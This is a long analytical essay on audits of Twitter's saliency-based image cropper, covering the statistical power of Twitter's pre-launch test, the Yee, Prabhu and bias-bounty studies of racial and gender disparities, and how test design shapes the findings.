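The pre-launch test that Liz Kelley cited in September 2020 was a paired test, much like the ones users improvised that month. According to Twitter's October post, engineers combined two faces in one picture, in random order, ran the saliency network on it and recorded which face contained the highest-scoring point. They did this 200 times for each of four comparisons: white with Black, white with Indian, white with Asian, and male with female. Randomising the order kept position bias from favouring either group, and the engineers could see the highest-scoring point, whereas users saw only the crop. But Twitter published no counts to support its finding of no bias and did not identify the photographs.

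### What 200 trials can detect

In 200 trials, a cropper that treats two groups alike will pick each about 100 times, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.1. Each group's total will fall between 86 and 114 about 95 per cent of the time, a margin of 7 percentage points either way. In a sign test, the cropper must pick one group at least 115 times, or 57.5 per cent of the time, for p to fall below 0.05.

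Suppose the cropper really picks the white face 54 per cent of the time. In a test of 200 pairs, it would pick the white face 108 times on average, and would reach the threshold of 115 in only about 18 per cent of such tests. In the rest, the engineers would conclude that they had found no bias. Reliably detecting a preference that small would take about 1,200 pairs, six times as many as they used.

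Even a perfect split of 100 wins each would have been consistent with a true rate anywhere from 43 to 57 per cent. Twitter could fairly have said that its test made a large bias unlikely. If the engineers reused a small set of faces, the trials were not independent and the test was even weaker.

### Ten thousand pairs of celebrities

In May 2021 Yee and colleagues published a much larger test. They gathered 4,073 photographs of people with Wikipedia pages and took each person's gender and ethnic group from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. They sorted the ethnic groups into broader racial categories based on the US census and dropped subgroups with fewer than 100 people. That left 2,788 photographs, of 1,348 Black men, 621 Black women, 606 white men and 213 white women.

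The researchers compared the four subgroups in all six possible pairs. In each trial, they drew one photograph at random from each subgroup in the pair, joined the two side by side, and recorded which one contained the highest-scoring point. They ran 10,000 trials per pair. Under demographic parity, photographs from each subgroup would contain that point half the time.

The published percentages come in two forms, which makes them easy to misread. Twitter's summary of the study, *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021), gives distances from 50 per cent. Its "8% difference" in favour of women means that women won 58 per cent of the time and men 42 per cent, a gap of 16 points. Wired's *Twitter's Photo Crop Algorithm Favors White Faces and Women* (2021) gives the rates themselves. The table shows both forms, with the favoured group first. The last column gives the chance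 that a test with 200 trials would detect a preference of that size.

| Comparison | Rate for the favoured group (per cent) | Distance from parity (points) | Chance of detection in 200 trials (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women over Black men | 63.5 | 13.5 | 97 |
| White women over white men | 62 | 12 | 92 |
| Women over men | 58 | 8 | 59 |
| White women over Black women | 57 | 7 | 47 |
| White people over Black people | 54 | 4 | 18 |
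| White men over Black men | 52 | 2 | 7 |

If the cropper had the same overall preferences at launch and the photographs were similar, Twitter's comparisons of white with Black faces and male with female faces would both have shown no bias about one time in three. Both analyses can therefore be honest accounts of the same system.

The preference for white people was 7 points among women and 2 points among men. The overall figure of 4 points does not show this interaction between race and gender. The largest gap, between white women and Black men, combines the preference for white people with the preference for women. Users in 2020 had mostly tested pairs of men, where the racial difference was smaller. The cropper favoured the white man in 52 per cent of such pairs, so a handful of tests was bound to give mixed results.

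### How far the percentages reach

Yee and colleagues give a margin of error of ±1 percentage point for each rate. The margin is calculated as if the 10,000 pairs were independent, but each comparison involving white women reuses the same 213 photographs about 47 times each. The margin therefore describes how closely the random draws estimate the cropper's preference within this collection, and a different collection of celebrities would give somewhat different rates.

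This rough calculation assumes that the win rates of individual portraits typically vary by 25 points around their group's average. Allowing for the limited number of people then widens the margin of error to about 2.5 points for white men against Black men, enough to put the 2-point preference in doubt. For white women against Black men, the margin widens to about 3.7 points, still far smaller than the 13.5-point preference.

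Another limit of random pairing is that it averages out the quirks of single portraits, such as one unusually bright face, but not a difference that runs through a whole group's portraits. If photographers tended to light white actresses differently from Black athletes, that difference would remain however many pairs the researchers drew. Balakrishnan and colleagues would call this kind of test observational.

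The researchers checked whether the size of the pictures could explain the disparities. They scaled every photograph to a height of 256 pixels, ran 5,000 more pairs per comparison and got similar results. Scaling also meant they didn't need the black padding they had added when two photographs differed in height, so the padding is unlikely to have caused the disparities.

The highest point usually fell on a head but sometimes fell on lettering or a logo, so a win in this test did not always mean that the cropper had picked a face. Yee and colleagues warn that such pictures could make a group seem favoured when the cause was a background or a piece of clothing.

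Twitter's researchers also examined complaints that the cropper focused on women's bodies. They tested 100 tall photographs of each sex, all with more than one salient region, and found at most three per sex where the crop was away from the head. In those few, the network had usually picked out something like the number on a sports jersey. Prabhu and colleagues then chose photographs more likely to produce crops centred on the body. They used full-length pictures of women at red-carpet events, standing in front of walls covered in logos. Of 336 such pictures, 138 (41 per cent) gave crops centred on the body. The two results are compatible because the rate depends on which photographs are tested.

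The racial labels came from Wikidata, which records ancestry or ethnic identity, and people with the same ancestry can look very different. Yee and colleagues suggest skin tone as an alternative because it relates more directly to what is in the picture. According to Wired, they had hoped to use a collection built for testing systems by skin tone, but ran into licensing problems. Their results therefore show how the cropper treated photographs of people whom Wikidata's volunteers had recorded as Black or white, not how it would respond to a change in skin tone alone.

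### Scoring each picture alone

In the most revealing variant of the experiment, the researchers ran the network on each photograph separately instead of joining the pictures, and recorded the highest score it gave each one. They then compared these scores across all possible pairs, which meant more than 800,000 comparisons for white and Black men alone.

The cropper still chose women more often than men, but it now chose Black men over white men more often than not, and it favored white women over Black women by a smaller margin. Yee and colleagues concluded that the network's score for any part of a picture depends on the whole picture.

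A portrait's score also depends on its neighbour. This undermines the convenient assumption about order swaps that each face has the same score in every picture and position only adds to it. The cropper could therefore prefer McConnell to Obama when their portraits share a picture, even if Obama's portrait would score higher alone. Beating one portrait also doesn't guarantee beating another that scores lower on its own.

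There may be a simpler reason for part of the reversal. Jacobsen (2021), in *Regimes of recognition on algorithmic media*, notes that the network's designers describe a saliency map as a probability distribution over the places where people look. The values in such a distribution add up to one across a picture, so a face on a plain background can have a high peak because the background takes up little of the total. If the scores that Yee and colleagues compared worked this way, the highest scores from separate pictures are not quite comparable, while two faces in a joined picture are always scored on the same scale. Under either explanation, the joined version is closer to what users saw, since the cropper had to choose within a single picture. But two studio portraits joined together are not much like a snapshot of friends, and Yee and colleagues did not measure how often the cropper cut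 Black people out of ordinary group photographs.

### Contrast as an explanation

Yee and colleagues suggest that the network may respond to contrast, and they offer three ways this could produce the disparities. They call these explanations "speculative and not yet conclusive".

The first is that most of the celebrity photographs had dark backgrounds, against which lighter skin stands out more. This would fit the reversal, because joining two dark pictures changes what each face stands out from. It also fits an informal test by Vinay Prabhu, in which the cropper chose Black faces more often across 92 pairs of men on a white background. However, in a later, larger test by Prabhu and colleagues, also with white space between the portraits, Twitter's cropper chose white people more often than Black people of the same sex.

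Dark eyes may also affect the crop, because the highest-scoring point in an image sometimes fell on an eye, and a dark eye contrasts more strongly with light skin. In a small additional test, the cropper favoured Asian people over Black people 62 per cent of the time and over white people 60 per cent of the time, each with a margin of error of 4 points. Yee and colleagues reason that Asian and white people in the collection had similar skin tones but Asian people had darker eyes. This fits the idea that eye contrast matters, but the two sets of portraits could have differed in many other ways. The researchers kept the result out of their main findings because they had few photographs of Asian people.

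The third suggestion concerns women, whose heads earlier research had found to vary more in light and dark than men's, partly because of make-up. The network's maximum score, which is the only one the cropper uses, tended to be higher for women's photographs than for men's, but the median scores did not show the same difference.

If dark backgrounds cause the preference for white faces, replacing them with light ones should weaken or reverse it, whereas a preference caused by the contrast between eyes and skin should remain. A two-by-two design that varied background and skin tone could help separate these explanations, and a further edit could change eye colour. Yee and colleagues inspected the photographs but did not edit backgrounds or eyes, so both explanations remain hypotheses based on the patterns they saw.

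Jacobsen recounts that in September 2020 Dantley Davis suggested the cropper was not explicitly racist, because it responded to contrasts between pixels and not to particular faces. Yee and colleagues reply in effect that contrast would not excuse the disparity even if it fully explained it. A Black man is just as absent from the preview if the cropper leaves him out because his face stands out less from a dark wall. Engineers can use such an explanation to decide what to change, but it would be a defence only against the complaint that someone at Twitter intended the result.

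### How taking the top score amplifies small differences

Yee and colleagues partly blame the cropper's last step, which always centred the crop on the single highest-scoring point. They call the result "argmax bias", after the mathematical term for the input at which a function is largest.

When two points in a picture have nearly equal scores, the rule always picks the higher one. Yee and colleagues illustrate this with a group photograph of AI researchers. Using the second-highest-scoring point instead of the highest moves the crop from the bottom of the picture to the top, which shows a different set of people.

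The same rule can enlarge a small average difference between groups. Suppose faces from one group score 0.50 on average and faces from another 0.49, and individual scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. A cropper that always takes the higher score will pick the first group in about 56 per cent of pairs and the second in about 44 per cent, so a 2 per cent difference in average score becomes a 12-point gap in how often the groups appear. A cropper that chooses at random in proportion to the same scores will pick the first group about 50.5 per cent of the time.

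Taking the top score makes existing differences in score matter more, but it does not create a preference for one group. If the differences had nothing to do with race, the cropper would still leave someone out of every picture, but it would leave out Black and white people equally often. Popularity may then multiply any differences between groups, because a few pictures account for a large share of what people see, and everyone who sees one of them gets the same crop. Yee and colleagues suggest that viewers may come to associate an event with the person shown in the preview, though they say only studies of users could confirm this.

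Choosing the point at random would have reduced the disparity, but the same photograph could get a different crop each time someone posted it, and occasionally the crop would land on a blank wall. If a picture had two faces at opposite ends, averaging the highest points would center the crop on the gap between them. The researchers also considered letting users choose from several suggested points, letting them pick any point, and not cropping at all.

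### What outsiders could not have found

Twitter's users could in principle have found the disparities themselves by joining thousands of celebrity portraits, posting them and counting which faces the previews showed. They could also have tested the contrast explanation by changing the backgrounds, which the company's own researchers did not do.

Some parts of the analysis required the network's scores, which users could not see. A preview of a single portrait does not reveal its score, so users could not have run the variant that scored each photograph alone, or discovered that the preference between white and Black men then reversed. They also could not have seen the near ties behind the argument about amplification, or compared the highest and median scores for men and women.

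That advantage narrowed in May 2021, when Twitter released the code for its analysis. Prabhu and colleagues used the released cropper for their own audit. The training data remained less open, because Twitter had named three public eye-tracking datasets but had also mentioned data from a third party. Yee and colleagues did not examine whether the people whose gaze was recorded had looked longer at lighter faces, so the source of the cropper's bias toward them is unknown.

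The public collections of gaze recordings show that the network imitated the habits of few people. In a chapter of *Algorithmic Regimes* (Jarke, Prietl and colleagues, 2024), the mathematician Paola Lopez describes one collection with 24 viewers for each image and another with 15 viewers in all. Many of the people recorded were students.

### Twitter withdraws the cropper

Twitter began testing uncropped previews on phones in March 2021 and introduced them for everyone on 5 May, two weeks before it announced the results of the study. According to Wired, the change covered only single photographs posted from the phone app, and Twitter still used the saliency cropper on the website, on posts with several pictures and on thumbnails. The company said it planned to stop using it on the website too. Twitter now cropped unusually tall or wide pictures around the centre. A preview of Arcieri's strip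 cropped this way would have shown blank white space and neither Obama nor McConnell.

Yee and colleagues also give reasons for removing the cropper that do not depend on the 54 per cent figure, or on whether contrast explains it. They argue that automatic cropping would be a problem even if it favoured all groups equally often, because equal rates take no account of what a picture means. Cropping out the darker-skinned of two people means one thing if the caption describes them as software engineers and another if it describes them as criminals. The researchers also object to the idea that every picture has a best crop that a machine can predict from eye movements. They would rather let the person posting the picture decide.

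Lopez, whose chapter also appeared as a paper at the 2023 FAccT conference on fairness in computing, is more sceptical of the company's response. She draws on the philosopher Michel Foucault, who held that power and knowledge produce each other and that resistance arises inside relations of power. In her account, users' complaints and the studies of bias were a successful form of resistance, because Twitter gave up the cropper. But the company also used the language of bias to stabilise its position. It could have disputed the findings, since small changes to the test pictures can alter the results. By accepting them and inviting the public to look for further harms, it presented itself as fair and transparent without giving up much, and kept its advantage in knowledge and resources. She criticises the public competition that followed more than the study or the withdrawal.

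Lopez also doubts that engineers could have repaired the cropper by imposing parity. The network does not detect people or race, so Twitter would have had to add another system to classify the people in each picture, and that system would have its own errors and biases. This is a good objection to correcting each crop as it happens, but a weaker one to retraining the network and then checking it on a labelled set of photographs, which would not require classifying users' pictures.

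Lopez's account of the company's motives is harder to test. If disputing the findings would have exercised Twitter's power and accepting them stabilised it, it is hard to say what response would have counted against her theory. Twitter did give critics something they could use by publishing an unfavourable study with its code, but it kept the details of the pre-launch test private. When Wired asked who had the final say on whether an algorithm was too unfair to use, a spokesperson did not answer. Lopez acknowledges that she relied on public statements, which hide any disagreements among Twitter's staff. After Elon Musk took over the company in 2022, he shut down the ethics team that had worked on the study.

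## The cropping test repeated with standardised face photographs

Yee and colleagues could not tell whether Twitter's cropper was responding to the celebrities' faces or to how photographers had lit, dressed and framed them. Portraits from a single studio leave fewer possible explanations. Vinay Prabhu, who studies algorithmic bias, ran a quick cropping test on such portraits, from the Chicago Face Database, in September 2020. He then ran a much larger one on portraits from the same database with John Whaley and Abeba Birhane, which appeared in 2022.

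### What the studio holds constant

For *The Chicago face database* (Ma, Correll and Wittenbrink, 2015), volunteers put on a grey T-shirt and sat at a fixed distance from a camera set to their eye level, with a white cloth behind them and three lamps trained on them. For the neutral portraits, the researchers picked the picture of each person that looked most neutral and had the head upright and facing the camera, with both ears equally visible. They edited out earrings, piercings and facial hair, matched the colour temperature, and put everyone on a plain white background. They also rescaled the pictures so that the central part of each face was about the same size.

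These rules eliminate most of the explanations that Twitter users proposed in 2020. Nobody in the database wears a red tie, the neutral portraits contain no broad smiles, and Madland's beard would have been removed in Photoshop.

The faces still differ in bone structure, hairstyle and the shape of the nose and eyes, and some of these features vary with ancestry. Their contrast with the background also differs, even when the background is the same for everyone. Suppose the white background has a brightness of 250 on the scale from 0 to 255, a light-skinned face averages 180 and a dark-skinned face averages 90. The light face differs from the background by 70 and the dark face by 160. On a black background, the light face would stand out more. The two faces have equal contrast only if the background's brightness is midway between theirs, and that midpoint changes with every pair.

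A test on these portraits can therefore show whether a cropper favours one group's faces under studio conditions, but not whether skin, hair, facial structure or contrast is responsible. The database includes measurements that could help. *Future research directions*, a web page by the 2022 audit's authors, suggests that physical measurements such as nose length and width might predict the crops better than self-reported race. A tester could check this by testing whether race still predicts the winner among pairs with similar differences in those measurements.

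The database's ratings of attractiveness, trustworthiness and other impressions are harder to use for this purpose. Ma and colleagues told raters to judge each face against others of the same race and gender. If a Black woman and a white man have the same attractiveness score, each was therefore compared with a different group, which makes matching them on that score less reliable.

A drawback of standardisation is that it tends to reduce the diversity of methods, as Lakshmi, Wittenbrink and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *The India Face Set*, which extends the database. Studio portraits in matching grey T-shirts are also unlike most photographs people post, so a cropper could treat these pictures evenly and still favour one group in ordinary snapshots, or the reverse.

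### Ninety-two pairs on Twitter

Prabhu posted 92 pictures on Twitter, each pairing a white man with a Black man. The cropped preview showed the Black man's face in 52 of them and the white man's in 40, according to Gizmodo (2020).

A fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in four (sign test, p = 0.25). Either group would have needed 56 wins for p to fall below 0.05. The cropper's true rate of choosing the Black face in such pictures could plausibly have been between 46 and 67 per cent. That range includes both an even split and a slight preference for white men, similar in size to the one Yee and colleagues later found among celebrities.

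The test was evidence against a large preference for white faces in these pictures. The cropper chose the Black face 52 times and the white face 40 times, a result about 75 times as likely from a cropper with no preference as from one that picks the white face 60 per cent of the time. Against a cropper that picks the white face 54 per cent of the time, the ratio is only about 3.5, so a modest preference for white faces remained possible.

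People nevertheless drew firm and conflicting conclusions from the result. Gizmodo reported that the cropper had "slightly favoured darker skin", but regarded the users' informal tests as strong evidence of the opposite. Prabhu told VentureBeat that other people treated the 40:52 ratio as proof that the cropper was not racist. Yee and colleagues wrote that the experiment was too small to settle the question of bias, but elsewhere in their paper they cited its result as a preference for Black faces that supported their theory about backgrounds.

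The result was close to even and came from unusual pictures, so both sides could use it. Defenders of the cropper could say that a controlled test had found no preference for white faces, and critics could reply that the controls had removed the conditions that caused the problem. Both points are fair, but 92 pairs of studio photographs are not enough to show that the cropper was unbiased in general or that it favoured Black faces.

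Prabhu had planned a fuller test and meant to publish the results on a Twitter account called Cropping Bias. He told VentureBeat that he was reconsidering because he feared it would "embolden apologists", and he argued that no technical fix could make this kind of cropping unbiased. His worry was reasonable, because people were already misusing the result of the first, small test. But dropping the fuller test would have left that result as the only controlled evidence in public.

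### Three croppers and 3,000 strips

In the larger audit, Prabhu and colleagues kept the dimensions and white gap of Arcieri's picture of Obama and McConnell. McConnell's portrait had been taller than Obama's, so they gave every portrait a height of 887 pixels, the average of the two. They generated 500 random strips for each of the six possible pairings of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and ran all 3,000 through systems from Twitter, Google and Apple.

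Google's service returned a crop of the requested shape. Apple's software offered only a preset crop, so the researchers found the highest point on Apple's saliency map and applied Twitter's cropping rule to it. The Apple results therefore show how Twitter's previews might have looked with Apple's model.

In the table, the first number in each cell is the number of wins for the first group named. Google's cropper sometimes chose the white space in the middle and showed neither face.

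| Pairing | Twitter | Google | Google, neither face | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black man, Black woman | 231–269 | 294–120 | 86 | 161–339 |
| Black man, white man | 206–294 | 265–128 | 107 | 363–137 |
| Black man, white woman | 52–448 | 299–99 | 102 | 389–111 |
| Black woman, white man | 256–244 | 196–193 | 111 | 385–115 |
| Black woman, white woman | 91–409 | 209–180 | 111 | 396–104 |
| White man, white woman | 149–351 | 287–119 | 94 | 317–183 |

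Across the four pairings of a Black person with a white person, Twitter's cropper chose the white face 70 per cent of the time, while Apple's model chose the Black face 77 per cent of the time. Google's cropper chose the Black face in 62 per cent of the strips where it showed either face, although it chose Black women and white men almost equally often when they were paired. Twitter's cropper also favoured white women over white men by more than two to one, while the other two systems favoured the men.

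The comparison between companies is the strongest part of the audit. Hair or contrast could explain any one system's results as well as skin tone could. But all three systems received the same strips, so the photographs alone cannot explain why Twitter's cropper picked the white woman over the Black woman 409 times and Apple's model did so only 104 times. The systems must respond differently to something in those pictures.

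Some descriptions of these results do not match the counts. The paper's text lists white men against Black women among the pairings in which Twitter's cropper removed Black faces far more often, but the table shows that the cropper kept the Black women slightly more often. In an interview with Computer Vision News (2022), Birhane said that Apple's algorithm favoured white faces, but the published counts show that it kept Black faces more often in all four pairings of Black and white faces. The counts are more reliable, because the paper's discussion of Apple's results for white women agrees with them.

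### Position and repeated portraits

Prabhu and colleagues do not report swapping the order of the faces. They describe each strip as a first face, a white space and a second face, and list the six pairings in a fixed order. If the group named first was always on top, the table cannot fully separate the effect of the faces from position bias.

Google's cropper favoured the first group in all six pairings, which is what a preference for the top of the picture would produce. Twitter's favoured the second group in five of the six. This pattern makes the effect of position a serious concern. A ranking of the four groups could also produce these results, because Google's winners follow the order in which the researchers listed the groups.

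Position alone cannot easily explain the Twitter column. In both same-sex comparisons between races, the white person was placed second. If the cropper had responded only to position, it should have chosen the second face about equally often in each, but it did so 59 per cent of the time among men and 82 per cent among women. Yee and colleagues also tried stacking pictures vertically instead of side by side, and saw little change in Twitter's saliency maps for the individual portraits. That is reassuring, but it does not test the effect of exchanging the top and bottom faces. Running every strip in both orders would have required only 3,000 more crops per system.

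The second weakness is that the same people appear repeatedly. Lakshmi and colleagues count 197 Black and 183 white people in the database, an average of about 95 in each of the four groups. If the audit drew on all of them, each portrait appeared about five times in any pairing of 500 strips and about 16 times in the whole audit.

Treating the 500 strips as independent gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. If the win rates of individual portraits vary as much as the calculation for Twitter's celebrity test assumed, the margin is about 8 points. Twitter's 59 per cent rate for white men over Black men would then be just outside the margin around an even split, and its 82 per cent rate for white women over Black women would still be far outside it.

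### Whether a light background favours darker faces

Yee and colleagues suggested that lighter faces were chosen more often because the celebrity photographs had dark backgrounds. If so, darker faces should be chosen more often on white backgrounds. The results for the 92 pairs were in that direction, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

The larger audit contradicts the simple version of this theory. The portraits' backgrounds and the space between them were white, yet Twitter's cropper favoured the white person in three of the four mixed pairings and chose the two almost equally often in the other. It also favoured white people more strongly than in the celebrity test, choosing white men over Black men 59 per cent of the time instead of 52, and white women over Black women 82 per cent of the time instead of 57.

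A light background is therefore not enough to make Twitter's cropper favour darker faces. Background contrast could still have some effect, but another feature could outweigh it. For example, the contrast between eyes and skin could have favoured white faces in both tests. The comparison doesn't isolate the background, because the celebrity pictures also differed from the studio portraits in clothing, expression and framing.

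Apple's and Google's results fit the background theory better. Apple named contrast as one of the main influences on its saliency model, and the model strongly favoured Black faces on a white background. But neither company's system has matching results on a dark background, so a preference for some other feature of those faces could also explain the counts.

Chance is unlikely to explain the conflict between Prabhu's two tests of Twitter's cropper. The cropper chose Black men over white men 57 per cent of the time in the first test and 41 per cent in the second. Even allowing for the repeated portraits, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in forty. The first test used previews on the live site, and the second used the code that Twitter had released. The arrangement of the pictures may also have differed, and small changes in arrangement greatly affected the cropper's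 choices.

### Choosing the settings to fit a conclusion

Prabhu and colleagues found that changes in lighting, background and picture shape could "radically transform" the results for the same faces. For this reason, they called the systems "incredibly brittle" and presented their testing method, more than any particular rate, as their main contribution.

The researchers uploaded two strips to Facebook, each showing the US politicians Chuck Schumer and Mitch McConnell. In a phone's web browser, the preview kept the top face in both strips and cut off the bottom one. On a desktop computer and in the phone app, it showed the white space in the middle. A tester could therefore report that Facebook showed the man on top or that it showed nobody, depending on where they viewed the preview.

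The choice of settings can therefore change which group a cropper appears to favour. A cropper might pick the white face in 65 per cent of pairs on a black background but in 35 per cent on a white background. A critic could publish the first result and the company the second. Both results would be real and others could reproduce them, so a larger sample would only make each side more confident.

A tester can also get a convenient answer by chance. If a tester tries 20 independent settings on a cropper with no preference, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will give a p-value below 0.05. Larger samples do not reduce that risk, because about one test in 20 of an unbiased cropper will still fall below the threshold. The tester has to report how many settings they tried, or correct the threshold to allow for them.

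The result also depends on how the crops are counted. Across 500 strips, Google's cropper picked a Black man 265 times, a white man 128 times and neither 107 times. Black men therefore appear in 67 per cent of the crops that show either man, but in 53 per cent of all crops. Testers must also decide how to prepare the portraits. The originals are wider than they are tall, so filling an upright panel requires trimming the sides or squeezing the face.

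Fixing the design in advance would limit these choices. Before seeing any crops, the tester would publish the list of faces, the dimensions, the background, the order of the portraits, the number of pairs and the rule for counting empty crops. Readers could then see whether the tester had dropped an unwelcome result or changed the counting rule. This works only if the tester has not already tried the settings in private. A company that knows its cropper does well on white backgrounds could specify one in its plan, follow the plan and still get a favourable result.

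Prabhu and colleagues copied the dimensions of Arcieri's viral picture, which gave them some protection against the charge of choosing dimensions to get a particular result. But that picture became famous because its result was striking, so its shape was hardly a neutral choice. It is also five times as tall as it is wide, so it poorly represents the pictures that most people post.

Reporting results for many settings addresses the problem that remains after planning the test in advance. A tester might use three backgrounds, three levels of lighting and three picture shapes, making 27 combinations. Testing 500 pairs of people in each combination, in both orders, would produce 27,000 crops. Using the same pairs throughout would ensure that differences between the combinations came from the settings. Twitter's released code makes a test of this size practical, but the same test would cost money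 on Google's paid service and be very laborious on a live site.

If the cropper chose the white face more often in 26 of the 27 combinations, the choice of setting could hardly explain the preference. If it chose the white face more often in 14 and the Black face more often in 13, quoting the result from any one combination as the cropper's racial bias would be misleading. The cropper could still favour one group overall, because some backgrounds and lighting conditions are more common than others in the pictures people post. To estimate the overall effect, the tester would have to weight the 27 results by how often each combination occurs on the site.

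## The 2021 bias bounty: computer-generated faces and emoji

In July 2021 Twitter offered prizes to outsiders who could find harms in the cropper that its own study had missed. It called the contest an algorithmic bias bounty, after the bug bounties that software companies pay for reports of security flaws. According to Twitter's *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021), the company shared the saliency network and the cropping code again, and accepted entries from 30 July to 6 August. Anyone with an account on HackerOne, a site that runs bug bounties, could enter. The organisers, Rumman Chowdhury and Jutta Williams of Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, had about four weeks to prepare the contest, according to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes of Twitter's decision to open up its image-cropping algorithm* (2021).

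Twitter had no scoring method to copy, so it wrote one, which Kucenko, Dennler and He (2025) describe in *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*. Harms from natural images earned more points than harms that required a doctored image. Denigration, stereotyping and under-representation earned more than damage to someone's reputation, mental health or finances. Four judges then raised the score for severe harms, harms to many users, sound methods and creativity, among other things.

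The Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against harmful AI, objected that awarding points for the number of people affected discourages entrants from looking for harms to small groups, such as trans people. The scoring scheme also gave entrants little reason to report that a feature made no difference. Like the pictures that spread on Twitter in September 2020, the winning entries are therefore a selection of positive results.

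### Reading the score instead of the crop

Unlike users in 2020, entrants could run the network themselves and read the scores behind each crop, so they could measure how much an edit changed the scores rather than see only what the crop kept.

Suppose a tester lightens the skin in 30 portraits, and the maximum saliency rises by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02 between portraits. The average rise is 2.7 times its standard error, which is fairly good evidence that the edit raises the score. If each portrait's maximum saliency were 0.1 below that of its comparison picture, the same edit might not change any crops, and a tester who saw only previews would then find no effect.

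With the scores available, a tester also doesn't need a comparison picture, because the network can score one portrait before and after an edit. This is risky, though, because Yee and colleagues had found that portraits can rank differently when scored alone and when joined. To find out whether an edit would change a crop, a tester still has to join the original and edited portraits in one picture and try both orders.

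### Generated faces and latent space

Bogdan Kulynych, a doctoral student at the Swiss university EPFL, won the first prize of $3,500 using images of faces of people who do not exist. He generated them with StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network (GAN) that produces realistic portraits. A GAN consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator produces pictures, and the discriminator classifies pictures as generated or real. The generator is trained to produce pictures that the discriminator misclassifies as real photographs.

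The generator makes each face from a list of numbers, usually 512 in StyleGAN2. The set of all such lists is its latent space, and each point in that space corresponds to a picture. Nearby points give similar faces, so small changes to the numbers can gradually make a face older or turn it slightly to one side. Changing a visible feature such as age or skin colour usually means moving through the space in a direction that changes many numbers at once, and no single number controls the feature.

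Psychologists have used this arrangement to study how people judge faces. *Generative Neural Networks for Experimental Manipulation of Complex Psychological Impressions* describes a method in which volunteers rate randomly generated faces and researchers fit a function that predicts the rating from a face's position in the latent space. Moving a face in the direction in which the function rises most steeply strengthens the impression being rated. Kulynych did something similar, with Twitter's network in place of the volunteers.

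### How Kulynych searched

Kulynych used a generator that makes a picture of a face from a list of numbers. Starting with one face, he changed its numbers in small steps to raise the maximum saliency that Twitter's network gave the picture, keeping the list close to the original so that the face stayed recognisably similar. He then compared the pictures by eye and sorted the visible differences into categories such as lighter skin or a slimmer face.

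The Verge's *Twitter's photo-cropping algorithm prefers young, beautiful, and light-skinned faces* describes the study differently. In its account, Kulynych varied skin colour, slimness and how masculine or feminine each face looked, then checked which variants the cropper favoured. If so, this was an ordinary attribute edit, and he knew what he had changed without having to label it.

The most common change was in the skin. HotHardware's *Twitter Image Crop Algorithm Shows Racial, Age And Body Type Biases* and other reports give these shares:

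| Change that accompanied higher saliency | Share of cases (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Lighter skin | 37 |
| More stereotypically feminine features | About 25 |
| Younger appearance | 18 |
| Slimmer face | 18 |

In 37 per cent of cases, the steps that raised the score also lightened the skin. This does not mean that the cropper chose the lighter face 37 per cent of the time, which would imply a preference for darker ones. The figure also does not show how many of the remaining faces became darker and how many stayed the same. If the search darkened only 2 per cent of faces, skin colour probably mattered, but if it darkened 30 per cent, there would be little sign of a preference.

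ZDNet's *Could bug bounties help find biased algorithms*, based on an interview with Kulynych, gives the same 37 per cent figure for skin that became lighter, or warmer, more saturated and higher in contrast. If this broader description is correct, the share for lighter skin alone could be smaller.

The press coverage also omits the number of faces, which determines how precise the percentages are. They would fit a sample as small as 16, since six, four and three faces out of 16 make 37.5, 25 and 18.75 per cent, but also larger ones. With 16 faces, the true share for lighter skin could plausibly be from 15 to 65 per cent. With 200, the margin of error would be about 7 points either way. Any darkened faces would matter even more in a small sample. Six faces lightened and none darkened would give p = 0.031 in a sign test, but one darkened face would raise that to 0.125.

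### A search is different from a planned edit

Testers who plan their edits can find an effect of slimness or smooth skin only if they think to change those features. Users in 2020 proposed ties, smiles, beards and backgrounds, and reports of their tests do not mention slimness. A search doesn't require testers to guess which features matter, because it follows whatever changes raise the score.

The disadvantage is that several features change together. In a summary quoted by HotHardware, Kulynych attributes the higher saliency to "a combination of changes". Suppose a face starts with a score of 0.40 and the search raises it to 0.48 by lightening the skin and slimming the outline. The coder records both changes. But lightening alone might have raised the score to 0.41 and slimming alone to 0.47, so that nearly all the gain came from the slimmer outline. Scoring two more versions, one with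 only the lighter skin and one with only the slimmer outline, would complete a two-by-two design and show how each change affected that face's score. With published code, scoring them would take almost no effort once someone had made them.

The generator may also cause some of the changes. It learned from real photographs, and if the young women in them wear more make-up than the old men, making a face look younger may also add make-up. The generator may also produce some kinds of face more readily than others. *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator* (2024) reports on StyleGAN3, the successor to StyleGAN2, which Kulynych used. StyleGAN3's discriminator scored every photograph in FFHQ, a large collection of faces, and gave higher scores to brighter pictures. The lowest-scoring pictures were all dark. A generator trained to get high scores from this discriminator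 might lighten faces more easily than it darkens them. If StyleGAN2 has the same bias, some of the lightening in Kulynych's results could come from the generator.

Running the search in reverse, with steps that lower the saliency, could test this. If the cropper's preference explains the lightening, the reverse search should darken faces. If it lightens them just as often, the generator is the more likely cause.

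Kulynych's judgement also affected the results. Sims (2021), in *Twitter's image crop algorithm prefers younger, lighter, more feminine faces, study finds*, reports that he acknowledged doing all the coding himself and that his own notions of age and femininity shaped what he recorded. The categories may also overlap. Yee and colleagues had noted that women's heads vary more in light and dark than men's, partly because of make-up. If the search increased only the contrast between the eyes and the skin, a coder might record a more feminine face when the network was responding only to contrast. Two coders who did not know which picture scored higher could have shown how far such judgements agree, and a computer could have measured the lightness of the skin.

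Sims reports two more limits that Kulynych stated. The pictures had different backgrounds, which might have affected the scores, and the study could not identify every feature that the cropper favoured or show which mattered most. Backgrounds are a particular problem with generated faces because the generator makes the whole picture from the same list of numbers, so changing those numbers to lighten the skin can also darken the wall behind it.

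Kulynych did all this in a week. He told ZDNet that the pace made a false positive possible, and The Next Web's *Twitter's image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic* (2021) quotes him saying that there was "not enough time for rigor". He thought the risk acceptable because a bounty can reveal a possible harm years before anyone proves it. That is a reasonable defence if someone later tests the result more rigorously. His entry is good evidence that the cropper's score depended on more about a face than race and sex, the two features that Twitter had tested, but much weaker evidence of how strongly the score depended on skin tone.

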